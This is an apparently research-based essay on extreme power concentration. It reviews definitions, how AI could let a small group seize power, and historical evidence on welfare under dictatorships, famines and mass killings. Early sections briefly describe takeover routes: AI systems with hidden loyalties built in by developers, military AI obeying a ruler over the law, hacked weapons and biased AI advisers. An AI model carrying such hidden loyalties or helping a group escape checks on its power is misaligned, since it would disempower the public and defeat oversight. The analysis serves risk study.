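# What past dictatorships, corporate monopolies and dominant powers suggest about human welfare under extreme power concentration

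## What is extreme power concentration, and why consult history about it?

Power is concentrated when a few people make the decisions that shape the lives of many. The concentration becomes extreme when those few decide nearly everything important and nobody can check them. Party dictators, colonial companies and imperial governments have held something close to this power over particular populations, though never over the whole world. Advanced AI might let a very small group go further than any of them. We don't know how everybody else would then live, and the closest evidence is how people fared under past rulers, companies and empires.

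Researchers who study the AI case have not settled on one definition. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile that Rose Hadshar wrote in 2025 for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and later updated, describes a world in which a handful of people make every important decision about the future. A group that used AI to seize one government, even a powerful one, would not yet meet this demanding standard, because no single institution today makes all of those decisions. Hadshar treats such a seizure as one step towards that outcome.

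Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get what one wants even when others resist. Their definition requires that AI enable one actor or a small group to gain power, that this actor or group use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and that the result become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

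If a ruler decided everything for everyone and then lost power after ten years, Hadshar's definition of extreme power concentration would cover that decade. Stead and Hobbs's definition would not, because it requires the concentration to be irreversible. Hadshar argues separately that such a regime would probably be hard to reverse. Since no fallen dictatorship meets Stead and Hobbs's requirement, it is more useful for studying history to define concentration by who decides and who can stop them, and to treat its duration as something to find out. Stead and Hobbs themselves recommend historical case studies as a way to judge how likely and how severe the risks are.

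### How AI could concentrate power

Large undertakings have always needed many people, and those people could refuse to take part. Employers needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and officials, and commanders needed soldiers who would follow orders. AI that did all of this work would remove the need for them, and with it most of their bargaining power. According to 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. A small group with enough AI labour could attempt projects of that size without persuading anybody. Power would be more concentrated still if one developer had a large lead. The first company whose AI systems can do AI research might pull far ahead of its rivals, because those systems could help build better ones, which would do the research even faster.

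None of this has to happen, since the feedback from automated research may be weak, or competition may put equally capable models into many hands. Most people who hold power now, including voters, also stand to lose and would resist if they understood what was happening, which is why the same profile treats secrecy and biased AI advisers as concerns.

### How concentrated is power today?

Most people already live in autocracies, defined here as governments whose rulers the public cannot remove through free and fair elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) counts 6 billion people, or 74 percent of humanity, in autocracies at the end of 2025, and 2.2 billion in democracies. Of those in autocracies, about 3.8 billion live in electoral autocracies, where people vote but on unfair terms. The other 2.3 billion live in closed autocracies such as China and Saudi Arabia. In 2005,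 the world's population was evenly split between autocracies and democracies.

Those totals depend on where analysts draw the line. Nord and colleagues mark 21 countries as too close to the threshold to classify with confidence. India matters most because of its size. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022), last updated in April 2026, notes that the Lexical Index, a rival classification, still classifies India, with its 1.4 billion people, as a democracy. Counting India as a democracy would cut the number of people living under autocracy to about 4.6 billion, which is still more than half of humanity. Either way, these people live under some ninety separate governments, many of which leave large parts of private life alone. Extreme concentration, in which one small group decides nearly everything, is much rarer than autocracy, and nobody has achieved it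 worldwide.

Economic output is more evenly spread. The United States produces roughly 26 percent of world output at market exchange rates, according to the polling company Gallup, with the European Union at 18 percent and China at 17. The American share is slightly above the one-quarter maximum that 80,000 Hours gives for any country. At purchasing power parity, which values goods at the same prices everywhere, Statistics Times (2026) puts China's output 11.7 trillion international dollars ahead of America's this year, using projections from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Market rates are the better guide to what a state can buy abroad, while parity rates are better for comparing how much its own economy produces.

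Neither country is near half of the total. 80,000 Hours lists a starting share above 50 percent among the requirements for one country to outgrow the rest of the world combined. Growth has recently become concentrated in fewer countries. The IMF attributed 95 percent of it to 32 countries in October 2026, down from 54 in April, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). But the IMF blames an energy shock from war as well as uneven demand for AI, so the change is poor evidence of a lasting shift in power.

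Companies are far smaller. 80,000 Hours names Walmart as the largest by revenue, with $680 billion against world output of $110 trillion, or about 0.6 percent. Those figures fit 2024 better than 2026. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion this year, so a company would need sales of about $1.26 trillion to reach 1 percent. Comparing sales with world output also overstates a company's share. The notes to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* explain that gross domestic product adds up the value that producers add. A shop's sales also include what it paid its suppliers.

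By the same measure, AI developers are small. Yearly revenue of $100 billion is about 0.08 percent of this year's world output, and no AI developer is anywhere near 1 percent. But revenue is a poor measure of their position, because much of the leverage in the industry comes from controlling what everyone else needs. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

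Revenue could also change quickly. About half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and 80,000 Hours suggests that a similar fraction might one day pay for AI labour instead. A seller that received a tenth of that $50 trillion would earn $5 trillion, close to 4 percent of this year's world output and several times Walmart's share. This assumes a monopoly; if several sellers competed, prices would fall towards the cost of computing, and customers would get much of the gain.

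### Which past cases resemble an AI future?

A reference class is a set of past cases that people use to judge a new one. Three are relevant here, and each matches a different way AI might concentrate power.

Totalitarian states are the closest match for a captured government. They are autocracies that try to control all of social life, including belief, through one party, an official ideology and terror. 80,000 Hours describes several ways a small group could use AI to take over a state. Military systems might obey a head of state instead of the law. A developer might build hidden loyalties into systems that the government later adopts, or an attacker might hack many weapons at once. Whoever succeeded would control the police, the army and the flow of information, and no court or election could stop them. Stalin and Mao came close to that position, but they needed millions of officials,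 soldiers and informers to hold it. How far their record applies to a takeover with AI depends partly on whether those helpers restrained their rulers or made things worse.

If one company controlled the most capable AI, monopolies would be the more natural comparison. A monopoly is a market with one seller, and a monopsony is one with a single buyer, often the only employer in a mining town or on a plantation. In both, how people are treated depends heavily on exit, their ability to leave for something better. Most monopolists have operated under a state that could tax them, regulate them or break them up. An AI company too powerful for its government to control would more closely resemble company rule, in which a private firm governs a territory and its people, usually under a state's charter or concession.

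The remaining comparison is with dominant powers, or hegemons, which are states so much stronger than others that they set the terms others live under. A country with a decisive lead in AI could hold this position over the rest of the world. Its own citizens might keep their elections and prosper while foreigners, who have no vote there, had to accept the terms it set. Evidence about dictatorship at home cannot settle how those foreigners would fare, since a government can treat its voters and its foreign subjects very differently.

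Real events could mix all of these. In a fictional scenario that Hadshar wrote for the profile, a company called Apex AI wins three of the nine seats on an American council that oversees AI development, and supplies the council's security systems and advisers. By 2035 its executives could take over the council and dictate terms to other nations, but they find that subtle influence is enough. Because they run a firm, steer a government and shape foreigners' choices, a forecast for that world would have to draw on all three reference classes.

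Reasoning from first principles gives no clear forecast, because plausible arguments point in opposite directions. Unchecked power may attract and corrupt bad people, but a ruler who was completely secure and immensely rich might have little reason to oppress anyone. History at least records what people with great power over others did with it.

### How can anyone measure welfare in the past?

Welfare means how well lives go for the people who live them. It includes both suffering and flourishing. Flourishing means the good things in a life beyond survival and freedom from pain, such as health, freedom, relationships, knowledge and achievement. Nobody recorded welfare directly in 1930s Ukraine or the Belgian Congo, so historians and economists work with partial measures.

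Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected under normal conditions. Suppose a province of 10 million people usually loses 200,000 a year, and 500,000 die in a famine year. The excess is 300,000. If mortality had been falling and an analyst expected only 180,000 deaths that year, the excess would be 320,000. Much of the disagreement over famous death tolls comes from such choices of baseline and from gaps in the records. Some estimates of population loss are higher because they also include children whom starving couples never conceived. A count of excess deaths treats a shooting and a death from hunger equally, and it leaves out everyone who suffered but survived.

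Infant mortality, the number of babies per thousand live births who die before their first birthday, rises quickly when food, clean water or medical care fails. It is useful for comparing countries over long periods. But a dictatorship that vaccinates babies can still have low infant mortality even if it imprisons their parents.

Adult height is a less obvious measure of welfare. Genes set limits, but hunger and disease in childhood stunt growth, so a fall in a population's average height suggests that its people were hungrier or sicker as children. Armies and prisons recorded heights long before anyone calculated national income, and governments that falsify harvest figures rarely falsify the heights of their recruits. The effect can't be measured until the children have grown up. Average height can also mislead after a disaster, because if the smallest and weakest children die, the survivors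 may be taller on average than the full group would have been.

Income per person shows roughly what people could afford. Because it is an average, it can rise while most people get poorer, and it doesn't count safety or free time. A state that forces its subjects to work longer hours can raise output while harming them. Surveys of life satisfaction avoid some of these problems because people rate their own lives, often from 0 to 10. But such surveys hardly existed before the middle of the twentieth century, and people living under a secret police may not answer a stranger honestly. Others adapt to hardship and report that they are content.

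The measures can point in opposite directions for one regime, and a verdict that rests on only one of them deserves suspicion.

They also say little about total harm until someone counts the people and the years. A simple way to put the three together is

total loss = N × s × T

where N is the number of people affected, s is the average share of welfare that each loses per year, and T is the number of years. Take a terror regime that destroys 60 percent of the welfare of 8 million people for four years. The loss equals about 19 million good years of life. Now take a mild but worldwide regime that costs 8 billion people only 5 percent, for fifty years. That comes to 20 billion, about a thousand times as much. (When a regime kills people, T has to include the years they would have lived after it ended.) The sum assumes that small losses to many can outweigh terrible losses to a few, which some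 moral views reject. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst-off would put the two regimes closer together, or reverse their order.

No ruler in history has governed everyone, and death ended the rule of those who were never overthrown. AI might remove both limits, which could leave a regime with no rivals and no need of a successor. Even moderately bad treatment under such a regime would add up to an enormous loss.

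## How did totalitarian states cause mass death?

Totalitarian states killed people directly, by shooting, gassing and working them to death, and indirectly, by taking food from farmers who then starved. Under the four regimes with the worst records, hunger killed more people than execution did. Famine is also harder to interpret than execution, which is deliberate, because it may result from cruelty, indifference or a plan that went wrong. Our expectations of future rulers should depend partly on which of these three causes did the most damage.

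### How many people died?

The Soviet Union under Stalin, Nazi Germany, Mao's China and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia caused roughly 40 million to 90 million deaths outside combat. The table gives rounded versions of the estimates that historians and demographers cite most often.

| Regime | Executions and massacres | Hunger, camps and deportation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union under Stalin (1924–53) | About 0.8 million political executions on record | 5–10.8 million in the famine of 1932–33; at least 1.6 million in the camps; more in deportations and a post-war famine | 9–20 million |
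| Nazi Germany (1933–45) | Most of the 5–6 million Jewish victims; also Poles, Roma, disabled people and Soviet civilians | About 3 million Soviet prisoners of war; many people in ghettos and besieged cities | 11–21 million |
| China under Mao (1949–76) | Roughly 2–5 million in land reform and political campaigns | 16.5–45 million in the Great Leap famine; an unknown number in labour camps | 19–50 million |
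| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge (1975–79) | Perhaps half the total | The rest | 1.5–2.2 million |

After the Soviet archives opened, historians had fairly firm numbers for executions and a minimum for camp deaths. The famine death toll is much less certain. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, report estimates from 5 to 10.8 million. Officials failed to register many deaths, and comparing censuses from before and after the famine doesn't fully fix this, because infant deaths often went unregistered too. The historian Timothy Snyder counts about 6 million deliberate killings by Stalin's regime, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, camps and deportation. Robert Conquest, who worked before the archives opened, estimated about 20 million.

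Under Nazi Germany, deliberate killing and death from hunger partly overlapped. German forces let about 3 million captured Soviet soldiers die of starvation, cold and disease, and the officials who planned the invasion of the Soviet Union expected Soviet cities to starve so that the German army could eat. Snyder puts the deliberate killings at about 11 million. Higher totals include more of the civilians who died under occupation or as forced labourers, whose deaths are hard to separate from those caused by the war itself.

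Estimates of the death toll vary most for China. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites 16.5 million deaths from the demographer Ansley Coale, 30 million from Judith Banister and 45 million from the historian Frank Dikötter. Coale and Banister worked from censuses, surveys and official death rates, and they disagreed about how many deaths officials had missed. Dikötter used local party archives, and he also argues that at least 2.5 million of the dead died from beatings, torture or summary execution. If he is right, those years included one of the century's larger massacres, which is missed when every death is attributed to hunger.

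The Khmer Rouge killed somewhere between a fifth and a little over a quarter of Cambodia's people in less than four years, assuming a starting population of just under 8 million. The exact starting population is unknown because Cambodia held no census between 1962 and 1998. The regime drove townspeople into the countryside, put nearly everyone to work on collective farms and demanded three tonnes of rice per hectare, far more than most fields could yield. Local officials who feared punishment sent off the rice they owed and left their workers hungry.

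### Rummel's count of "democide"

The political scientist R. J. Rummel tried to group all of these deaths under one word, democide, which he coined for the intentional killing of unarmed people by their own or another government. He included deaths from lethal prison conditions and from famines that rulers knowingly caused or ignored. In *Death by Government* (1994), he estimated that democide killed about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987. He attributed some 62 million of these deaths to Soviet rule, 35 million to Communist China and 21 million to the Nazis.

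Rummel at first left out the Great Leap famine because he believed that Mao had not intended it. In 2005 he changed his mind about what Mao knew and added 38 million deaths, raising his figure for Communist China from 35 million to 73 million. He also added 50 million for colonial rule, and his total for the century rose to 262 million. The change to the China figure shows how much a democide total depends on judgements about intent.

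Critics object mainly to Rummel's method. He gathered published estimates, good and bad, and chose a figure between the lowest and the highest, so wild guesses at the top of the range raised his result. His Soviet total includes about 39 million deaths in the camps and on the way to them, more than twenty times the number in the camp records. Those records are certainly incomplete, since guards sometimes released prisoners who were about to die, but even three times the recorded number would be far below 39 million. The historian Tomislav Dulić checked Rummel's work on Yugoslavia and found that unreliable sources had inflated the estimates there as well. Rummel was right that governments killed unarmed people on an enormous scale, but his totals are too rough for comparing one regime with another.

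### How did the Great Leap Forward become a famine?

Mao launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China rapidly, using grain from the countryside to pay for it. About 80 percent of the population worked in agriculture. During the 1950s the state had merged private farms into collectives, abolished private ownership of land and banned private trade in food. By the end of the decade people worked under supervision for no wage and ate in communal kitchens. They were not allowed to store grain at home or move away. Meng and colleagues point out that this left the government as the only insurer against a bad harvest. A family that ran short could no longer buy grain or look for work in town.

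Officials then exaggerated their harvests. The party had punished more than half a million people for supposed disloyalty in the Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957, and a modest harvest report could look like a lack of faith in the Leap. Beijing announced 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958 and later corrected the figure to 200 million. Before the correction, food seemed plentiful, and the government moved workers from farming into steelmaking and construction. Grain output per head fell by about 15 percent in 1959.

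The state collected its share around November. It needed grain to feed the cities, to stock its reserves and to export in order to pay for foreign machinery. It had set each region's quota in advance and did not reduce it to match the smaller harvest. The share of the crop it took in 1959 was about 28 percent higher than the year before.

Officials who saw hunger in their own districts had good reason to keep quiet. That summer the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, had criticised the Leap at a party meeting in Lushan, and Mao had dismissed him and begun a new purge. Where deliveries fell short, some officials accused peasants of hiding grain and sent people to search for it.

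Village stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. Old people and small children died at the highest rates. The government began a systematic response only in the summer, after a large share of the deaths had already occurred. It sent workers back to their villages and let households cook for themselves and grow sweet potatoes on small plots. The next harvest was poor too, because weakened farmers had eaten their seed and picked crops before they ripened. In 1961 Beijing finally shipped large amounts of grain to the countryside and used up 30 million tonnes of reserves. That much grain would feed about 370 million people for a year at the survival ration Meng and colleagues use.

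### Why did people starve where the most grain grew?

Meng and colleagues studied 19 provinces with about 77 percent of China's population and found that, after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people kept an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. People needed about 804 to survive, an average over all ages that Meng and colleagues deliberately set high. The countryside as a whole therefore had nearly three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass starvation. Since millions died anyway, some places must have had far less than others.

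Unexpectedly, provinces that grew more grain per person had higher death rates during the famine, which was not the case in other years. False harvest reports could have created this pattern, so Meng and colleagues instead estimated each harvest from weather, soil, land area and rural population. They also used the 1990 census to count survivors by year of birth in 511 counties. Counties with good growing conditions had fewer survivors born around the time of the famine, which supports the result without relying on any statistics from the Great Leap years.

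Their explanation is the way the state set its quotas. Planners estimated what a region would grow, left its people enough to work on, and took the rest. Productive regions therefore had to hand over a larger share. If the harvest then fell short, the quota stayed the same and the farmers absorbed the whole loss. In a simplified form,

food kept per person = planned ration − (expected harvest − actual harvest)

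with every quantity measured per head.

Suppose two provinces have equal populations. Planners expect 500 kilograms of grain per person in the fertile one and 300 in the poor one, and want to leave 250 in each. They set quotas of 250 and 50. Both harvests then come in 20 percent below plan, at 400 and 240. After the state has collected its quotas, people in the fertile province have 150 kilograms each, and people in the poor province have 190. If anyone with less than 160 starves, the fertile province has a famine, although an equal division would have given everybody 170. (The numbers are invented.)

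Meng and colleagues roughly estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 percent of the famine deaths, which leaves more than half to other causes. They also tested whether fertile provinces had pursued the Leap more zealously. By most of their measures, such as attendance at communal dining halls, those provinces were if anything less zealous.

Meng and colleagues attribute Beijing's failure to adjust the quotas to a weak administration and to political tensions that made communication difficult. If a province reported a bad harvest, the central government could not easily tell whether the crop had failed or the peasants were hiding grain. Any large planned economy would have some of this trouble, but the party had made it worse by using its power to punish people who brought bad news.

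### Did ambitious officials make it worse?

Some provinces took much more grain than others, and one explanation is that their leaders wanted promotion. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, tested this explanation by comparing provincial leaders who were full members of the party's Central Committee with those who were alternate members, the rank below. Farley (2011), in *Displays of Loyalty…*, explains that full members had little chance of rising further, however hard they tried, because the Politburo above them had only about twenty seats, most held by veterans of the revolution. Alternates could still hope to become full members, which brought much greater privileges and status.

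Kung and Chen found that provinces led by alternate members had an excess procurement ratio about 3 percent higher than provinces led by full members. The extra procurement was associated with about 1.11 more deaths per thousand people, and they concluded that political rank alone explained 16.83 percent of the excess death rate.

Those numbers are now too doubtful to rely on. The American Political Science Review's editors, who had published the article, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that it may contain errors serious enough to make its core findings unreliable. They listed inaccurate descriptions of some statistical models and mistakes in compiling or calculating indicators. The original data are no longer available, so other researchers can't rerun the original analysis. Meng and colleagues had cited the result as a complement to their own, and they took one of their five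 measures of zeal, the size of the 1957 purges, from Kung and Chen. Their main finding about productive regions does not depend on that measure.

Career incentives remain a plausible reason why officials took too much grain. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014) made a stricter comparison, using only officials ranked close to the line between alternate and full membership. People just above and just below the line should be similar in most other ways, so a sudden difference in their behaviour is more likely to come from their rank. Near the line, the gap in grain procurement was three times as large as the average gap between all alternates and all full members. But China had only about two dozen provinces, and few of their leaders can have been near the line. The paper is also Kung's second attempt to test his own hypothesis. There is still no trustworthy estimate of how many people died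 because of these incentives.

### Was the Soviet famine incompetence or malice?

Stalin's government forced peasants into collective farms from late 1929. By the summer of 1932, more than 60 percent of rural households belonged to one, and almost 70 percent in Ukraine. By then the state had also exiled about two million people it classed as kulaks, or rich peasants, to Siberia and other remote regions. Many of the remaining peasants slaughtered or neglected their animals once they no longer owned them, and the number of horses fell by 42 percent between 1929 and 1932. The loss of livestock deprived farms of pulling power and a traditional reserve of food.

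Robert Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, who wrote the best-known economic history of the famine, regard its toll in Ukraine as an unintended result of bad weather and bad policy in a farming region. Others, including Conquest, see a deliberate attack on Ukrainians. The dispute stalled for lack of detailed data. Markevich and colleagues reconstructed much of that data from Soviet archives, including secret figures that only senior officials had seen. Their findings on grain in Ukraine are as follows.

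| Year | Harvest (million tons) | Taken by the state (million tons) | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% |

The state took less grain each year but a larger share of the harvest. After the 1932 harvest, rural Ukrainians had 0.5 kilograms of grain per person per day, against an official requirement of about 0.78. Without state procurement, they would have had 1.01 kilograms. Ukraine could have fed its own cities and still kept about 0.79 kilograms per person, and the rest of the Soviet Union had enough without Ukrainian grain.

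A shortage of food therefore cannot explain the famine by itself. Markevich and colleagues next asked who died, using 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. No Soviet records give famine deaths by ethnicity, so they compared provinces with different shares of Ukrainians. Stripped of its other controls, their model is

deaths = *b* × (Ukrainian share in the famine year) + *g* × (grain per head in the famine year)

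If people died because their own region had a poor harvest, *g* should be negative, since more grain would mean fewer deaths. If policy treated Ukrainians worse, *b* should be positive. The estimated *b* was large and positive, and there was no reliable sign that regions with more grain had fewer deaths. Taken literally, the estimate implies that a wholly Ukrainian province would have lost 51 more people per thousand than an equally productive province with no Ukrainians, compared with a normal death rate of about 21 per thousand.

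Several checks count against the possibility that some other feature of Ukrainian areas made them vulnerable. The same pattern appears among Ukrainians in Russia and Belarus, but not among other minorities or in the tsarist famine of 1892. Death rates dropped sharply at the border between Ukraine and Russia, but the drop disappears once the comparison accounts for how many Ukrainians lived on each side.

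Grain policy shows the bias more directly. In 1932 the state would have taken a share of the harvest 18 percentage points higher from a wholly Ukrainian province than from a comparable province with no Ukrainians. Even the plan Moscow published in 1928 left Ukrainian areas less grain than other areas with the same production target. Markevich and colleagues attribute about half of the anti-Ukrainian effect on deaths to procurement. Other policies may explain the rest, such as the January 1933 order that closed Ukraine's borders to peasants trying to leave. Ukraine also received very little aid in 1932, equivalent to about 15 grams per person per day.

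In their main calculation, Markevich and colleagues attribute 92 percent of famine deaths in Ukraine, and 77 percent in the three republics together, to bias against Ukrainians. The evidence that bias raised the death toll is much stronger than the evidence for these percentages. The percentages apply to the model's estimate of 2.26 million excess deaths in 1933, well below the usual estimates for the whole famine, and they leave out Kazakhstan, where another 1 to 1.5 million people died. When Markevich and colleagues used the number of survivors in the 1939 census instead of deaths, bias explained 50 percent of the missing people in Ukraine and only 14 percent in the three republics.

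The size of the harvest also mattered. In 1930 the state took far more grain from Ukraine without causing a famine, because the harvest was about two and a half times as large as in 1932. The bad harvest made people vulnerable, and policy strongly affected which of them died.

Historians have found no document in which Stalin orders a famine. Markevich and colleagues say their results don't reveal when the leadership decided to let Ukrainians die. The 1928 targets would not have caused starvation if harvests had been as large as planned. Perhaps the regime meant only to leave Ukrainians with less, and then chose grain over their lives when the crop failed. Its leaders certainly saw the countryside as an enemy. In August 1932 Stalin wrote that the government might lose Ukraine, and in May 1933, when the famine was at its worst, he accused peasants of waging a "silent war" against the Soviet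 state.

Incompetence alone is therefore a poor explanation of the Soviet famine. Planners' mistakes might have caused widespread hunger, but they would not have singled out one ethnic group on both sides of a border. Incompetence fits China better, because ethnicity made little difference to who died there, and the famine struck the party's own rural supporters, including people in its top leaders' home provinces. Even so, Mao continued the policy after Peng had warned him. Better information can correct a blunder, but it doesn't help when a ruler already knows that people are starving and has other priorities.

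### Is the root cause fanaticism or power?

Some researchers who study long-term risks count ideological fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800. They define fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and a readiness to use any amount of violence. The two exceptions are the Congo under King Leopold, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War. They also estimate that fanatical actors were responsible for 69 percent of all deaths from mass violence in the period.

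Much depends on how they drew up the list. It covers only intentional killing since 1800, so it leaves out the Mongol conquests and most of the deaths in the Atlantic slave trade. It also excludes accidental famines, so whether it includes the Great Leap famine, which killed up to 45 million people, depends on whether that famine is judged an accident. They proposed the theory and also classified the motives, and they acknowledge that many of their choices are debatable. They defend the focus on intentional killing because it reveals what rulers want, which may be the best guide to what those rulers would do with more power. That is a sensible reason when the aim is forecasting, but a list that leaves out many deaths with other causes is a weak test of whether fanaticism is the main cause.

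A critic of the fanaticism theory blames the imbalance of power itself. The Mongols had a superior way of fighting and European colonisers had superior technology. On this view, both would have conquered weaker peoples with or without an ideology. Rummel had also argued, from his democide figures, that governments kill more as their power becomes more absolute. The critic accepts, however, that Stalin's Great Purge of 1937–38 is hard to explain without ideology. Defenders of the theory reply that the United States had an overwhelming military lead from about 1990 to 2015, when wars between states and mass atrocities were relatively rare. They conclude that the values of the powerful matter most. The critic answers that values drift, and people with no power over a benevolent ruler cannot correct him if he changes.

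China after the famine is a problem for the theory that an imbalance of power alone explains mass death. The Communist Party kept its monopoly on power, and villagers still could not vote it out. But the state changed its policy, cutting procurement to about 10 percent of the harvest by 1965 and keeping it below 20 percent for the next two decades, and China had no further famine.

The Soviet case gives more support to the critic. The Bolsheviks had also seized grain during the civil war of 1918–22, and about five million people died in the famine of 1921. Peasant resistance then threatened the regime, so Lenin allowed farmers to trade again. By 1932 the party held much the same doctrine but had far more control over the countryside, and Stalin responded to resistance by sealing the borders of the starving regions. Lenin and Stalin differed in other ways, so the comparison proves little by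 itself, but it suggests that peasants had some protection while they could still threaten their rulers.

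## Do people usually fare worse under autocracy?

Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot are notorious because they were so destructive, which makes them a poor guide to the ordinary autocrat. Most of today's ninety or so autocracies have never killed on a similar scale. As a group, though, autocracies start more mass killings than democracies, suffer most of the large famines, and seem to do somewhat worse on income and health. The average income gap is small compared with the differences among autocracies.

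### How often do autocracies commit mass killing?

The count of mass killings depends on the threshold researchers set. *Assessing Risks of State-Sponsored Mass Killing* (Ulfelder and Valentino 2008) includes any episode in which state agents deliberately kill at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians from a particular group. Governments began about ninety campaigns of that size between 1955 and 2005, most of them during civil wars or other upheavals. *Triggers for Mass Killing* (Valentino 2016) reviews all 32 episodes that had begun since 1990.

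Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020), in *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset*, use a much lower threshold of 25 deaths a year because they also want to study campaigns that ended before they grew. They include killings by rebel groups as well as governments, but require evidence that the killers were targeting a political, ethnic or religious group as such. They count 201 episodes from 1946 to 2017 and class 85 of them as genocide or politicide (the mass killing of a political group), generally because at least 1,000 people died and the killers had announced or visibly prepared the campaign. Their count leaves out most victims of hunger. For example, they record neither of the two genocides that another dataset lists in Angola's civil war, partly because most of the civilian deaths were from disease and starvation.

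New mass killings are rare in any one year. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), a forecast from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, estimates that one begins in about 1.4 percent of countries each year, counting killings by governments and by other armed groups. If every country ran that risk every year, each would have about a 51 percent chance of at least one in fifty years (1 − 0.986⁵⁰). In practice the risk is concentrated in a few countries, and the project's *Methodology* lists a history of mass killing among the predictors.

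Butcher and colleagues also compared regime types. The table converts their estimates into odds relative to a closed autocracy with the same income, population, wars and coups. A figure of 2 means the odds of an episode beginning in a given year are twice as high.

| Regime | Government kills 1,000 or more | Government kills 25 or more from a targeted group | Other armed group kills 25 or more from a targeted group |
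|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Electoral autocracy | 1.7 | 1.1 (could be no difference) | 5.9 |
| Electoral democracy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 9.5 |
| Liberal democracy | Near zero | Near zero | 1.5 (could be no difference) |

Liberal democracies seem to have begun no government killings of either kind, so the model can't estimate exactly how much safer they were. In Butcher and colleagues' results, electoral democracy has a statistically significant link with targeted killing by governments, but the two kinds of autocracy do not. They nevertheless write that regime type has no significant link with such killing.

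Elections alone don't seem to protect people. Electoral autocracies did no better than closed ones, and on the first measure they did worse. *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly 2006) similarly found that massacres between 1820 and 1998 were less likely at very high levels of democracy, but that the risk did not fall steadily as countries became more democratic.

Closed autocracies do better in the last column, perhaps because they are better at suppressing rebels and militias. Governments were responsible for almost 5,900 of the roughly 76,500 deaths in deliberate attacks on civilians in 2025, according to Transcend's *Conflict Trends* (2026). Armed groups in Sudan were responsible for much of the rest. Weak government can therefore be as deadly as strong government, although Sudan's former dictator had built up the largest of those groups, the Rapid Support Forces, partly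 to protect his rule.

Researchers' choices about what to count also make democracies look less deadly. Valentino leaves out foreigners killed in colonial wars and wars between states, and several democracies have fought such wars.

Governments usually begin mass killings when they feel threatened. Valentino traced eight of his 32 cases to protests, strikes or riots, and another eight to a coup attempt or a first major rebel attack. Ten more followed a change of leadership or the rise of an opposition movement. *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings* (Perkoski and Chenoweth, 2018) examined 308 uprisings that aimed to overthrow a government, break away from it or expel an occupier. Governments killed at least 1,000 civilians in 68 percent of the violent uprisings and 23 percent of the mainly nonviolent ones.

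These figures complicate the lesson of the Soviet famines, where peasants seemed safer while they could still threaten the regime. A threat can win concessions, as it did from Lenin, or provoke a massacre. Perkoski and Chenoweth suggest that unarmed protest is safer because leaders fear less for their own lives and soldiers may refuse to fire on unarmed people. Part of the difference could also arise because people are more likely to take up arms against a government that is already killing them.

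### Do democracies prevent famine?

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy. He pointed out that a famine usually threatens only a small part of the population, often less than a tenth, so even a poor government can afford to prevent one. It can, for example, give the people at risk paid work so that they can buy food. But rulers don't go hungry themselves and may not bother. Elections give them a reason to act because voters can punish them, and a free press alerts them to hunger early and makes it hard to deny.

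India was Sen's main example. It suffered repeated famines under British rule but none on that scale after independence in 1947. When drought ruined harvests in the state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government's relief works employed about five million people at their peak. China had no opposition parties or free newspapers to force a similar response during the Great Leap famine.

*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) compared Indian states from 1958 to 1992. Governments did more to help after floods and crop failures in states where more people read newspapers. A 1 percent rise in newspaper circulation was associated with a 2.4 percent rise in public food distribution and a 5.5 percent rise in spending on disaster relief. All of these states held elections, so the comparison is better evidence about the press than about voting.

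Whether Sen's claim has exceptions depends on what counts as a famine and as a functioning democracy. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna found signs of perhaps 100,000 or more extra deaths even in Maharashtra. Malawi had an elected government in 2002, when a food crisis killed between several hundred and 3,000 people. In *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009), Olivier Rubin examined this crisis and others in Niger and the Indian state of Bihar, and concluded that elections and newspapers do not reliably produce a timely response.

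Sudan is a more serious exception. About 250,000 people died in a famine in the south in 1988, when the country had an elected prime minister. Militias that his government armed had raided the region and stolen its cattle. Sen could answer that this was hardly a functioning democracy, because the civil war had prevented voting in much of the south. But if a democracy counts as functioning only where everyone at risk has political influence, Sen's claim gives little reason to expect an elected government to prevent famine among people it rules or dominates without giving them a vote.

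In *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, Plümper and Neumayer (2009) explain why an elected government might let people starve. If the hungry are few, helping them may lose the government more political support than it wins. Plümper and Neumayer predicted that famine would kill fewer people in democracies but would still kill some, and their data fit that prediction. This weaker version of Sen's thesis is easier to defend. Most autocracies get through most years without famine, so democracy mainly seems to prevent a rare disaster.

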